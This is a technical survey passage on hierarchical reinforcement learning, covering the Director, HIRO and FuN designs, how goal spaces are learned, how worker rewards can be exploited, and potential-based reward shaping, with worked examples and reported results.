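HIRO's ant received its own coordinates and the target's, along with a reward at every step based on its remaining distance to the target. Hafner, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Hierarchical Planning from Pixels*, wanted a hierarchy that could learn from camera images and rare rewards. They also objected to FuN's worker receiving the task reward, because this made it hard to tell what the manager contributed. In the standard version of their system, Director, the worker learns only from the subgoal reward, as in Dayan and Hinton's original design.

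Director has four parts that learn at the same time:

- The **world model** compresses what the agent has seen so far into a state vector of 1,024 numbers. It learns to predict the next state and reward from the current state and action, so the agent can practise on imagined experience.
- The **goal autoencoder** compresses each state vector into a short code and learns to reconstruct the state from it. The code has eight positions, each with eight possible values.
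- The **manager** chooses a new code every K = 8 steps, and the autoencoder's decoder expands it into a full state vector, the goal g.
- The **worker** observes the current state and g and chooses an action at every step.

The code makes the manager's job easier by replacing 1,024 continuous numbers, which are hard to choose well, with eight choices among eight values. This still allows 8⁸ codes, or about 16.8 million. When Hafner and colleagues had the manager choose the 1,024 numbers directly, this approach worked surprisingly well on some tasks but failed on those with rarer rewards.

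The worker's reward is a variant of cosine similarity that Hafner and colleagues call max-cosine:

r_t = (g/m) · (s_{t+1}/m), where m is the larger of ‖g‖ and ‖s_{t+1}‖

Suppose the goal is (2, 0) and the state reached is (1, 0). The two vectors point the same way, so their cosine similarity is 1, but m is 2, so the reward is (1, 0) · (0.5, 0) = 0.5. The worker earns the full reward of 1 only if the state matches the goal in both direction and length.

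The manager receives the task reward and a smaller bonus for reaching unfamiliar states. The bonus is the autoencoder's reconstruction error. The autoencoder trains on states the agent has already visited, so a large error suggests the state is new. Without this bonus, the manager might keep choosing familiar goals because the worker has had the most practice at reaching them.

In each round of training, Director uses stored experience to update the world model and the autoencoder. It then imagines 16 steps from states in that experience, using the current manager and worker. For the manager's update, it keeps every eighth state and adds up the rewards in between, so each imagined run contains only two manager decisions. A learned value function estimates the rewards that would follow. For the worker's update, it cuts the run into eight-step pieces, each with a single goal. The worker's value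 function is trained as if the goal stayed the same after the piece ends, so the worker can also learn to pursue goals that take longer than eight steps. In practice, the manager often chose the most distant goals the worker could reach.

Imagined experience also reduces the non-stationarity that HIRO addresses by correcting its stored experience. Every imagined run uses the current worker, so the manager never learns from an outdated worker's results. However, this approach relies on an accurate world model.

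**Ant mazes.** Hafner and colleagues put the ant in four mazes of increasing size. It had a first-person camera and sensors in its joints but no coordinates, and it earned a reward only while touching the goal object. Each episode lasted 3,000 steps. They compared Director with Dreamer, a flat agent that uses the same kind of world model, and Plan2Explore, a flat agent with an exploration bonus. Dreamer succeeded only in the smallest maze. Plan2Explore made some early progress there, but its movements were so erratic that the ant often flipped over. Director learned to reach the goal reliably in all four mazes.

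In the pin pad tasks, the agent moves a square around a screen and has to step on three to six coloured pads in the correct order. It earns 10 points for a complete sequence and nothing for a partial one. Dreamer sometimes found the sequence with three pads and failed with more. Plan2Explore did well with three, earned some reward with four, struggled with five and failed with six. Director found the correct sequence in all four versions.

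These comparisons are stronger evidence for a hierarchy than FuN's, because the flat agents share Director's world model and one of them also has an exploration bonus. They don't show that subgoals are enough on their own, because Director failed in the ant maze without the manager's exploration bonus. It did worse there when the worker received a bonus too, so the benefit comes from combining subgoals with exploration at the manager's level. Hafner and colleagues left separating the reasons for Director's success to future work.

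Director also learned a wide range of ordinary tasks, including many Atari games and robot-control problems, with the same settings throughout. Its world model can turn goals into images, so people can inspect them. In the ant maze, the manager's goals first showed a coloured wall partway along the route and then the goal object. In Pong, the goal was just a screen with a higher score. This left nearly the whole task to the worker, including learning how to beat the opponent, so a good result in Pong is weak evidence that the manager was dividing up the work.

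### The three designs side by side

| System | Form of the goal | Worker's subgoal reward | Who receives the task reward | Time scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FuN | A direction in a learned state space | Cosine similarity between goals and movement, averaged over 10 steps | Manager and worker | New goal at every step, looking 10 steps ahead |
| HIRO | A desired change in the raw state | Negative distance to the target state | Manager only | New goal every c steps, with the target fixed in between |
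| Director | A full state of the world model, chosen through an 8×8 code | Similarity to the goal in direction and length | Manager only, in the standard version | New goal every 8 steps, often further than 8 steps away |

### What work from 2025 and 2026 kept and replaced

HIRO's interface is still in use. *S3* (2026) keeps the relative goals and the distance reward, and adds a term to the manager's reward. *Incorporating Spatial Information into Goal-Conditioned Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Graph Representations* (2025) adds a learned map of how states connect and extra rewards for both levels. *HERAKLES* (2025) uses FuN as a baseline, still with a ten-step horizon and a manager discount of 0.999.

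Liu and Jing kept HIRO's rule for updating goals but changed how the manager learns their value. When HIRO replaces the goal in an old record, the manager learns about the replacement and not directly about the goal it chose. In the trained systems they examined, only 27.9% of the training examples still contained the original goal. Their method learns a separate value for each number of steps left before the manager's next decision. If the manager decides every ten steps, then after four steps the system updates its estimate for six steps left using the next reward and its estimate for five steps left. With one step left, the update uses an estimate for a new goal.

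This makes old experience easier to reuse, because the environment responds to a single action the same way whatever goal the worker had. The method succeeded 32.8% of the time on Ant Fall, compared with 9.6% for the paper's version of HIRO. On Ant Push, it succeeded 14% of the time compared with 0%, but there were only five runs, and the uncertainty range for that gain includes zero.

Director's autoencoder can produce any state the agent has seen, including states the agent can't reach from where it is. In *Multi-Resolution Skills for HRL Agents*, Sharma, Hoffmann and Namboodiri (2025) modified Director by training four goal generators, one each on pairs of states 8, 16, 32 and 64 steps apart. The manager chooses among these and a fifth, unrestricted generator.

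Their tests also check Director's original results. In each of two ant mazes, Director scored about 2,000, while DreamerV3, a newer flat agent, scored zero despite training four times as often. The new method scored slightly higher than Director, but the difference was within the variation between runs. Director was weaker on tasks that need quick, precise movement. On a running task with a simulated cheetah, it scored 435, compared with 866 for the new method and 922 for DreamerV3.

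*DHP* (2025) keeps the division between manager and worker but trains with a reward based on whether a state is reachable. In text environments, *SCOPE* (2025) trains its manager in a simulation that includes the trained worker, similar to Director's use of imagined experience. Some robot systems express the goal in words instead of a vector. *Orbis 2* (2026) groups Director with one such system, Hi Robot, in which a model trained on images and text works out the next step and passes it to a low-level policy.

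Two other approaches change how the levels learn. HIQL learns one value function from stored data and derives both the manager's and the worker's policies from it. *Efficient Hierarchical Implicit Flow Q-learning for Offline Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds on HIQL with more flexible policies. These policies helped a great deal when the agent was a simple moving point, but not consistently when it controlled the legs of an ant or a humanoid.

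Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, used neither an explicit goal nor a subgoal reward. They first trained a sequence model, the type of network behind language models, to predict the actions in recordings of skilled agents moving between coloured locations. The recordings didn't include the agents' subgoals, but simple classifiers could identify the current subgoal from the model's internal activity. They then froze the model and trained a second network to steer it by changing that activity. The second network also learned when to switch from one behaviour to the next.

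In the final stage, reinforcement learning chooses only the steering signals and treats the frozen model as part of the environment. Because the worker no longer changes, the manager doesn't face the non-stationarity that HIRO had to correct for. In a grid world and with a simulated ant, the system learned to visit longer sequences of locations, in new orders, from rare rewards, while ordinary reinforcement learning on the same sequence model failed. But the approach needs recordings of agents that are already good at the component skills, whereas HIRO and Director learn those skills from scratch.

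## Choosing the space in which goals are expressed

The designer of a goal interface must decide which quantities a subgoal refers to. The simplest choice is the full raw state, every variable the agent observes. A designer who knows the task can instead pick a few of those variables, such as the ant's horizontal position. The third option is a learned code, a short vector that a neural network (the encoder) computes from the state. The encoder can learn jointly with the policies, as in FuN, or from a separate objective, as in Director, whose autoencoder learns to reconstruct states.

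A small goal space makes the manager's choice easier but may omit something the worker needs. Using the full state avoids this problem, but if the agent observes images, the manager has to produce a target image. *Learning Subgoal Representations with Slow Dynamics* (Li, Zheng et al., 2021) argues that a hierarchy without compression has no advantage over a flat agent, because the manager still has to explore a space as large as the original.

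### Codes that lose information

Suppose the worker's reward is −‖φ(s′) − g‖, the negative distance between the code of the state it reaches and the manager's goal. If the encoder φ maps every state to 0, the worker meets a goal of 0 at once and receives a reward of −5 for a goal of 5, whatever it does. The worker therefore learns nothing from the reward. An encoder trained only to raise the worker's reward would tend towards this outcome, because moving all the codes together is easier than reaching a target. Options can also collapse, as described earlier, but here the subgoals themselves no longer distinguish between states.

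A code can also keep most states apart and still drop a distinction the task needs. *Action-Sufficient Goal Representations* (Hyeon, Park and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that moves left or right along a number line. The value of a state depends only on how many steps remain, so a code that gives the distance |s − g| is enough to calculate it exactly. But from position 5, goals 4 and 6 both have the code 1, so the worker can only guess which way to go. The signed difference s − g gives 1 for goal 4 and −1 for goal 6, which tells the worker the direction.

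Hyeon and colleagues call a code action-sufficient if

I(A; G | S, Z) = 0

Here A is the best action, G the goal, S the state and Z the code. The quantity I measures how much information the goal adds about the best action once the state and code are known. If goals 4 and 6 are equally likely, this quantity is one bit for the distance code and zero for the signed difference. Hyeon and colleagues prove that a code can preserve values perfectly and still fail this test. This matters in practice because HIQL, the method described earlier that learns from stored data, takes its goal code from its value function.

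They also tested many codes in a four-by-four grid with a gripper and two cubes, a problem small enough for exact calculation. A code that gave only the direction to the goal tended to succeed even though it left out the distance. A code that gave only the exact value left the worker unable to tell apart goals with the same value. Across all the codes, success depended much more on information about actions than on information about values.

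### FuN's safeguards

FuN learns its goal space jointly with its policies. To keep the goals from becoming meaningless, it treats the state vectors as fixed in the manager's update and stops the worker's gradients from reaching the manager's goals.

*FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* tested the second safeguard by training goals with the worker's gradients. This version did much worse than the full system, but it also had no subgoal reward, so the test doesn't show which of the two changes caused the drop in performance.

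Another version, which used positions in the learned space as goals instead of directions, also did much worse. Vezhnevets and colleagues had expected directions to work better because a worker can shift the state in a given direction more reliably than it can reach an arbitrary position. A direction, such as swimming up for air in the submarine game Seaquest, can also mean much the same thing in many situations.

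These safeguards block shortcuts, but they don't specify what the code should contain. Some useful subtasks may have no goal that expresses them.

### HIRO's comparison with a learned space

When they introduced HIRO, Nachum and colleagues tested a version whose goals used a learned space instead. Their imitation of FuN, described earlier, made three changes to HIRO, and they also tested each change separately. This table gives success rates for the three navigation tasks described earlier and, for Ant Gather, the number of apples the ant collects minus the number of bombs it hits.

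| Version | Ant Gather (score) | Ant Maze | Ant Push | Ant Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIRO | 3.02 | 99% | 92% | 66% |
| With goals in a learned space | 0.03 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| With FuN's way of training the manager | 0.41 | 0% | 56% | 1% |
| With FuN's reward for direction | 0.85 | 16% | 6% | 7% |
| With all three changes | 0.01 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The learned space was the most damaging of the three changes, which fits Nachum and colleagues' view that goals in such a space mean little until the encoder has improved.

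This is good evidence that adding a simple encoder to HIRO doesn't work, but it is weaker evidence against FuN. The encoder was a small network inside a system that reuses old experience, so old goals may no longer refer to the same states as the encoder changes. FuN is less exposed to this problem because it discards its experience after each update.

HIRO's goals also weren't entirely raw, because they left out the ant's velocities. Some of the same researchers later described this choice in a paper as "a type of oracle", since it gives the system information about which variables matter. The comparison was therefore between a learned space and one that a person had already simplified.

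### A bound on what a goal space can lose

That later paper, *Near-Optimal Representation Learning for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Nachum, Gu and colleagues, 2018), derives a limit on how much task reward a hierarchy can lose because of its goal space. In the simplest case, the manager sets a goal at every step. Take any state and any action the agent could choose there, and find the goal that makes the worker produce the most similar result. The mismatch is the total variation distance between the two sets of probabilities for the next state, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have no outcome in common. Let ε be the largest mismatch over all states and actions. Then

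SubOpt ≤ 2γ/(1 − γ)² · R_max · ε

SubOpt is the largest gap in value, over all starting states, between the best policy of any kind and the best policy that uses these goals. R_max is the largest possible magnitude of a reward.

With γ = 0.99 and R_max = 1, the factor in front of ε is 19,800. Returns then lie between −100 and 100, and no policy can fall short by more than 200, so the bound is informative only if ε is below about 0.01. In a deterministic environment, such as a simple grid, every mismatch is either 0 or 1. A single move that no goal can bring about therefore makes ε equal to 1, even if the agent never needs that move.

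For a manager that sets a goal every c steps, the factor simplifies to 2γR_max/((1 − γ)(1 − γᶜ)). With c = 10 it is about 2,070, and the bound becomes informative when ε is below about 0.1. But ε must now cover every possible ten-step behaviour. It is a weighted average over the ten steps, with about 91% of the weight on where the agent ends up.

With these numbers, the bound is a poor guarantee, but it suggests what an encoder should learn. Its code should let the manager bring about any result the worker's actions could produce, and can leave out everything else about the state.

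Nachum and colleagues turned this idea into a training objective. A second network takes the current state and the next c actions and predicts the codes of the states that follow. Training moves the codes of the actual later states closer to the prediction and pushes the codes of randomly chosen states away from it. If all the codes collapsed to one point, the actual later states would be no closer to the prediction than random ones, so the objective penalizes collapse. The guarantee doesn't apply to the trained system, because the theory requires the worst-case error to be small, whereas training reduces the average error over recorded experience.

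They tested a two-number code on the ant tasks, including new ones in which the ant pushes a small block. They compared it with the ant's horizontal coordinates, the whole observation, an encoder trained jointly with the policies, and a variational autoencoder, which learns to compress and reconstruct observations. They trained each system for 10 million steps and compared the median of ten runs. Except on tasks with a simple moving point, only the new objective came close to the hand-picked coordinates, and most of the other methods made no progress.

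The code also worked when the ant's coordinates were replaced with a top-down image of five by five pixels. In Ant Maze, it recovered the shape of the corridor even though no one specified which variables gave the ant's position. HIRO's original goals did about as well as the coordinates when the ant could observe its position, but much worse with images.

In a task where the ant had to push a block through a corridor, the learned code responded much more to the block's position than to the ant's. This suits the task, whose reward depends mainly on the block, although the encoder's objective doesn't include the task reward. An encoder trained in Ant Maze was also useful without further training in a maze with a different orientation and in Ant Push.

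According to Nachum and colleagues, the variational autoencoder performed poorly because it had to reconstruct everything, including unimportant and highly variable details such as joint velocities. Reconstruction did work in Director, whose autoencoder compresses the state of a world model instead of the raw observation.

### Slow features

Li and colleagues proposed a simpler objective in a system called LESSON. The manager makes decisions on a slow time scale, so they wanted goals to refer to things that change slowly, such as a robot's location, and not to noisy sensor readings. Their encoder minimizes

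‖φ(s_t) − φ(s_{t+1})‖² + max(0, m − ‖φ(s_t) − φ(s_{t+c})‖²)

The first term keeps the codes of consecutive states close together. A collapsed code, which is the same for every state, would make this term zero, so the second term penalizes states c steps apart if their codes are less than m apart. For example, let c = 10 and m = 1. A collapsed code has a loss of 1. A code that moves 0.1 per step in a straight line has a loss of only 0.01, since the first term is 0.1² and the second is zero.

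Li and colleagues also prove that, for a goal space with a fixed number of dimensions, choosing the slowest features leads to the widest exploration. Random behaviour already covers most values of fast-changing features, so goals expand exploration more when they push the agent along the slow ones. The proof assumes a deterministic environment, independent features and a worker that reaches its goals perfectly. It also leaves out the task reward, so it can't show that a slow feature is relevant to the task.

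### Goal spaces that drift

Even a code that hasn't collapsed causes problems if it keeps changing. Suppose a doorway has the code (3, 1), and the manager learns to set that code as a goal. After more training, the encoder gives the doorway the code (1, 4) and a dead end the code (3, 1). The same goal now sends the worker to the dead end and rewards it for getting there, so the manager's past experience with that goal is out of date. A changing worker also makes the manager's problem non-stationary, but this drift in the codes would do so even if the worker were perfect.

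Li, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Active Hierarchical Exploration with Stable Subgoal Representation Learning*, showed such drift in Ant Maze. Between 150,000 and 200,000 training steps, the encoder moved the same set of states to noticeably different places in the goal space. This also interfered with exploration, because the agent looked for unfamiliar areas by counting its visits to each cell of the goal space. At the edges of the explored area, the encoder kept moving states to new cells, so the counts didn't rise with further visits and the agent could keep treating familiar places as new.

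Their system, HESS, uses an objective like LESSON's and adds a penalty for changing codes that already work well:

λ(s) ‖φ(s) − φ_old(s)‖

Before each update, HESS ranks its training examples by their loss on the original objective. It sets the weight λ(s) to a positive value for a chosen percentage with the lowest loss and to zero for the rest. Codes for newly discovered states can therefore change freely, while those for familiar states stay roughly in place. A lower learning rate would also reduce drift, but it would slow learning for all states. HESS also keeps the encoder fixed for several episodes at a time.

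Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Balancing Exploration and Exploitation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Latent Landmark Graphs*, kept a penalty similar to the first term of LESSON's objective but replaced the second term because they thought it could produce a degenerate set of codes. LESSON's second term stops pushing two states apart once their codes differ by a required amount. The replacement keeps shrinking as the distance between codes grows, so minimising it always favours more separation. Their system outperformed LESSON and HESS on simulated robot tasks with rare rewards, but it also chose subgoals in a new way, so the result doesn't show how much the new codes helped.

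### Codes that allow for uncertainty

*Probabilistic Subgoal Representations for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang et al., 2024) argues that LESSON and HESS rely too much on comparing states close together in time. Its system, HLPS, uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model in which similar inputs tend to have similar outputs. A neural network computes an initial code for each state, and the Gaussian process then adjusts these codes so that similar states get similar codes.

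Suppose the network proposes the codes 1 and 3 for two states, and the model assumes that both the true codes and the noise in the proposals have a variance of 1. If the states are almost identical, the adjusted codes are both about 1.33. This is below the proposals' average of 2 because the model also pulls every code towards zero, its default. If the states are very different, the adjusted codes are 0.5 and 1.5. Since similar states get similar codes, a random disturbance that barely changes the state should have little effect on its code.

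Wang and colleagues made the ant tasks harder by adding random noise to the ant's position and using random starting points and targets. They also counted a run as successful only if the ant finished within 1.5 units of the target, rather than the 5 units allowed in the original HIRO tests. HLPS outperformed LESSON and HESS at all three noise levels, including zero, and its performance fell less as the noise increased.

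In Ant Fall, HLPS's goal space changed little after 5 million steps. The other two systems' goal spaces kept shifting and placed the start and the target close together, even though the route between them was long. This is a serious fault when the worker's reward depends on distance in the goal space, because a worker at the start can appear to have almost reached the target.

All three systems with learned goal spaces also outperformed HRAC, which uses a hand-picked space. HIRO's 2018 result was the opposite, which suggests that learned goal spaces had improved a great deal. But the systems also differed in other ways, so their better performance doesn't show that a learned space is better in itself. The comparison with HESS also calls for caution, because its designers had tested it with fixed starting points and targets.

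### Training the code with the worker

In 2026, Hyeon and colleagues tested whether the information missing in their number-line example also matters for robots. They started from a recent version of HIQL, which trains its goal code with the value function and then freezes it. They instead trained the goal encoder together with the worker, which learns to choose the actions that worked well in recorded data, given the current state and the goal's code. Training therefore pushes the encoder to keep whatever distinguishes one good action from another.

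They first separated the worker's performance from the manager's by supplying perfect subgoals in tasks with a robot arm and cubes. The worker succeeded much less often with the value-based code than with the new one. The value function itself was not to blame, because its estimates nearly always rose as the robot approached the goal. Hyeon and colleagues then tested complete hierarchies with different kinds of goals:

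| Form of the goal | Two cubes | Two cubes, noisy data | Three cubes | Three cubes, noisy data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw state | 27% | 24% | 23% | 6% |
| Autoencoder code | 35% | not tested | 24% | not tested |
| Code trained with the value function | 26% | 25% | 16% | 10% |
| Code trained with the worker | 42% | 29% | 41% | 19% |

The raw state contains all the information the worker could need, but it did worse than the code trained with the worker. Hyeon and colleagues attribute this to irrelevant detail, which makes the goal harder for the manager to predict. A good code therefore has to give the worker enough information while staying simple enough for the manager to predict. Their formal test covers only whether the code is informative enough for the worker.

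The benefit was larger on some harder tasks. With four cubes, the success rate rose from 1% with the value-based code to 28% with the new one. In an image-based cube task, it rose from 5% to 53%, though that comparison had only three runs. On the easiest task, with two cubes, a flat agent reached 69% and beat every hierarchy tested.

These results are compatible with FuN's, where letting the worker's gradients train the goals went badly, because the gradients change different parts of the system. In FuN's test, they trained the manager's output directly, so nothing tied a goal to a particular result. In Hyeon and colleagues' method, they train the encoder. The code still describes a state that actually occurred, and the manager learns to predict that code.

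*Latent Representation Alignment for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) goes further by letting gradients from both policies adjust the code in a HIQL-style system, which slightly improved performance on maze tasks. The manager's gradients could make the code constant, because a constant code is the easiest to predict. But the worker and the value function use the same code and need it to distinguish between states, which should counteract this tendency.

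## Writing the worker's reward so that it is hard to exploit

After choosing the goal space, the designer has to decide how much subgoal reward each state or step earns. A badly chosen formula lets the worker exploit it by collecting reward without achieving the result the manager wanted. Researchers have observed agents finding some of these exploits. Others can be derived mathematically from a formula, but nobody has reported a worker using them.

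### Scoring how close a state is to the goal

Suppose the manager's goal g is the vector (3, 4), which has length 5. The table scores three states s in the same direction from the origin: the goal itself, a state twice as far out, and a state very near the origin. In the last row, m is the larger of the lengths of g and s.

| Reward | Formula | State (3, 4) | State (6, 8) | State (0.03, 0.04) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
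| Negative distance | −‖g − s‖ | 0 | −5 | −4.95 |
| Inner product | g · s | 25 | 50 | 0.25 |
| Inner product scaled by the goal | g · s / ‖g‖² | 1 | 2 | 0.01 |
| Cosine similarity | g · s / (‖g‖ ‖s‖) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Max-cosine | g · s / m² | 1 | 0.5 | 0.01 |

Both inner products give the worker twice as much reward for overshooting the goal as for reaching it. Cosine similarity gives all three states the maximum reward because it ignores length. Negative distance and max-cosine are highest at the goal.

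Hafner and colleagues chose max-cosine for Director because plain cosine similarity lets a worker that stays near the origin satisfy any new goal with a tiny movement. If the manager changes the goal from (3, 4) to (−4, 3), a worker at (3, 4) has to travel about 7.07 units to reach it. A worker at (0.03, 0.04) can get the full reward by moving only about 0.07 units, to (−0.04, 0.03).

Director was also tested with four of these rewards: max-cosine, the two inner products and negative distance. Max-cosine and both inner products performed well across the tasks, although the inner products encourage overshooting. Negative distance did substantially worse, even though its highest value is exactly at the goal. The test didn't include plain cosine similarity, so the case against it rests on the argument about the origin, not on experimental results.

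Hafner and colleagues suggest that inner products did better because they let the manager leave parts of the goal unspecified. If the goal is (3, 0), the inner product is 9 for both (3, 0) and (3, 9), because the zero in the goal cancels the state's second number. Negative distance gives 0 for the first state and −9 for the second. This explanation fits the two inner products better than it fits max-cosine, which gives (3, 9) only 0.1. Max-cosine penalizes small differences less, giving (3, 1) a reward of 0.9.

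The overshooting loophole may have done little harm because Director's manager learns from the task reward. If a goal reliably makes the worker overshoot, the manager can learn to use that goal where overshooting helps and avoid it elsewhere. The experiment doesn't test this explanation, but its results suggest that a reward shouldn't be chosen only by checking where its maximum lies.

### Loopholes in distance, direction and progress

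Negative distance works better when the goal space consists of positions, as in HIRO, and *S3* describes it as a common choice of worker reward in 2026. Its main weakness is that straight-line distance doesn't account for walls. Suppose the subgoal is one unit away on the far side of a wall, and the way round takes nine steps. If the worker has ten steps, standing still gives a penalty of 1 per step, or 10 in total. Walking four units along the wall, one unit past its end and four units back gives a total penalty of about 21, because the worker first has to move away from the subgoal. The detour earns a higher total reward than standing still only if the worker has at least 21 steps.

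*Incorporating Spatial Information into Goal-Conditioned Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Graph Representations* measures distance in its learned goal space. This is meant to keep the reward low when a subgoal is close in the original state space but hard to reach.

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Timed Subgoals* (2021) describes two alternatives to rewarding the worker for closeness to its subgoal. A designer can reward movement in a requested direction or penalize every action that doesn't immediately achieve the subgoal.

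*FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (FuN) uses cosine similarity to reward the worker for moving in the goal's direction, so the reward ignores how far the worker moves. With a goal of (0.6, 0.8), movements of (6, 8) and (0.006, 0.008) both score 1, which gives the worker no incentive to move quickly. FuN's worker also receives the task reward, which can provide that incentive.

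A progress reward depends on how far the worker moves toward the subgoal, not on whether it arrives. Moving from ten units away to nine earns as much as moving from two units away to one and stopping there. *HILONet* (2020) points out this weakness and adds a separate reward that the worker receives only for achieving the subgoal.

The penalty on every action avoids both problems. Hovering outside the target is penalized like any other delay, and the fastest route earns the highest total reward. However, every action receives the same penalty until the worker first succeeds, so the reward gives an untrained worker no information about which way to go. The subgoal also has to count as achieved once the worker is within some threshold of it, and the worker earns nothing extra for going further in.

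Some rewards depend on activity instead of a result. *Learning and Exploiting Multiple Subgoals for Fast Exploration in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Xing, 2019) lets the manager tell the worker to change one block of the screen. The worker's reward is based on the share of all pixel changes that fall inside that block. If nothing else on the screen is moving, the worker could collect this reward by stepping back and forth inside the block. Another subgoal gives a reward of 0.01 whenever the worker chooses an action in the requested direction. Under this formula, the worker would be rewarded even for walking into a wall. Both loopholes are only theoretical, since Xing reports neither behaviour and the worker also receives the task reward.

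### A robot arm that learned not to grasp

A student project from a 2026 Stanford reinforcement learning course gives a more detailed record of exploits that appeared in training. The students applied HIRO's design to a simulated robot arm that had to pick up a cube and carry it to a target. Nearly every change they made to the rewards led to a new problem.

The first version of the worker's reward was HIRO's distance reward, computed from six of the 42 numbers describing the state: the gripper's three coordinates and the cube's three. This penalized the worker for the cube's position before it could move the cube, and it learned almost nothing. For example, if the gripper is 20 cm from its requested position and the cube is 30 cm from its own, the combined distance is √(20² + 30²), or about 36 cm. Moving the gripper all the way to its requested position lowers this only to 30 cm.

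The students then applied the cube's part of the penalty only while the robot was holding the cube:

r = −(gripper's distance) − (cube's distance, if held)

The worker learned to approach the cube and never close its gripper. In the following example, the gripper and the cube start together, and the manager's goal is for both to be 30 cm away. The gripper can move 10 cm per step, and closing it takes one step.

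| Step | Reward for moving the empty gripper | Reward for grasping and carrying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −20 | −30 − 30 = −60 |
| 2 | −10 | −20 − 20 = −40 |
| 3 | 0 | −10 − 10 = −20 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | −30 | −120 |

Changing the distances doesn't help. For any path the gripper takes, holding the cube adds a penalty of zero or more, so never grasping is always at least as good as grasping, and the worker had found the best policy for the reward it was given.

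Next, the students added a bonus for holding the cube, written so that the robot couldn't earn extra reward by repeatedly grasping and dropping it. Videos showed some improvement, but the robot still rarely touched the cube, so the students added a reward for moving the gripper closer to it. The robot then approached faster, but it hovered just above the cube and collected the reward without grasping.

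In their discussion, the students describe this approach reward as the manager's. The hovering was therefore a different kind of failure from the earlier failure to grasp, in which the worker could earn its own reward without achieving the manager's goal. Here the manager was rewarded for being near the cube, so even a worker that achieved every goal could have ended up hovering.

To stop the hovering, the students removed the distance between arm and cube from the manager's reward, leaving only a reward for moving the cube. The robot then seldom received any reward, so it struggled to discover grasping. They also tried a bonus for lifting the cube once the robot held it, but the robot lifted it slightly and stopped. When they gave a bonus for staying still near the target, to reduce shaking, the robot halted just inside the threshold instead of placing the cube accurately. The students don't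 specify in their write-up which level received the holding, lifting and stillness bonuses.

Some versions eventually worked. The best one expressed goals as the relative positions of the gripper, cube and target, compressed into four numbers. Its peak success rate was 31% without the extra shaping rewards and 100% with them. A flat agent also reached 100%, with fewer interactions and a higher reward. In a separate pair of runs, the robot never learned the task when the students gradually removed the worker's task reward. The subgoal reward may therefore have contributed little to the best version's success.

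This was a student project on one short task, and each evaluation used only 16 episodes, so 31% means five successes. The students describe the exploits without counting them. The project shows that such exploits happen, but not how common they are or whether a more experienced team could have avoided them.

### Adding guidance that cancels out

The holding bonus used potential-based shaping, a method from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is higher for states that seem closer to success. On each move from s to s′, the agent receives an extra reward:

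F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

To see what this adds over a whole run, take the discounted sum:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The potential of s₁ appears first as +γΦ(s₁) and then as −γΦ(s₁), so it cancels. The same happens to every state except the first and last. After T steps, the sum is

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the run goes on forever and the potentials are bounded, the first term shrinks to zero. If the run ends, the designer can set the potential of every final state to zero. Either way, this leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. Every policy gains or loses the same amount, so the best policy does not change.

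For the robot arm, let Φ be 10 while the robot holds the cube and 0 otherwise, with γ = 0.9. The robot grasps the cube, holds it for one more step and drops it.

| Step | Shaping reward | Discounted to the start |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp | 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9 | 9 |
| Hold | 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1 | −0.9 |
| Drop | 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10 | −8.1 |
| Total | | 0 |

The robot gains nothing by repeating this cycle. With a simple bonus of 10 for grasping, it would collect the bonus on every cycle. Adding a penalty of 10 for dropping the cube wouldn't fully cancel the bonus, because the penalty comes two steps later and is discounted to 8.1. Each cycle would still give a net reward of 1.9, and repeating it forever would have a total discounted value of about 7. The factor γ in the formula removes this gain.

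This result guarantees that an agent can't do better by going in circles. It is commonly stated as saying that a cycle earns no shaping reward, which Bahrpeyma (2026) corrects in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. Single steps in a cycle can earn a positive reward, and the total for the cycle isn't always zero. For example, if the robot starts with the cube in its gripper, then drops it and picks it up again over three steps, the total is 7.29 − 10 = −2.71. The robot would get the same total if it held the cube for all three steps.

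Ng and colleagues used the theorem to trace some known failures of reward shaping to bonuses that don't have this form. In one case, an agent learning to ride a bicycle was rewarded for moving towards its goal and could gain extra reward by riding in circles. They also proved that no other kind of bonus for moving between states is guaranteed to be safe unless the designer knows more about the environment.

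*Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (Khabibullaev and Dandekar, 2026) shows how much the form of the bonus matters, even for a flat agent. Agents were trained to cross a nine-by-nine grid through an opening in a wall or a strip of lava. In one condition, the agent earned a bonus for each step that reduced its straight-line distance to the goal and lost nothing for moving away. A round trip between two squares takes six actions, including turns, and earns up to 0.118. Repeated forever with γ = 0.99, it gives a discounted return of about 2, comparable to the return for reaching the goal.

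None of the 20 agents trained with this bonus learned the task, and nearly all of their test episodes contained loops. When Khabibullaev and Dandekar used the same distance in the potential-based form, all ten agents learned the wall task and seven of ten learned the lava task. This is strong evidence of an exploit, because the researchers had fixed the comparison in advance and changed only the reward. The agents had no manager, but the rewards add up the same way for a worker rewarded for progress towards a subgoal.

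### What shaping cannot repair

The theorem guarantees that shaping preserves the best policy under the original reward, even if that reward is mistaken. In the gated cube reward, never grasping was already the best policy. Adding a correct potential for holding the cube leaves the totals of −30 and −120 still 90 apart if rewards aren't discounted, and can't reverse their order if they are. The potential might lead the robot to try grasping more often early in training, but the robot would stop if it then learned the best policy. To make grasping worthwhile, the designer has to change the underlying reward, for example by rewarding the worker when the cube reaches its requested position.

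For the same reason, shaping the worker's reward can't make a subgoal useful. The guarantee covers only the best way to earn the subgoal reward, not the task reward.

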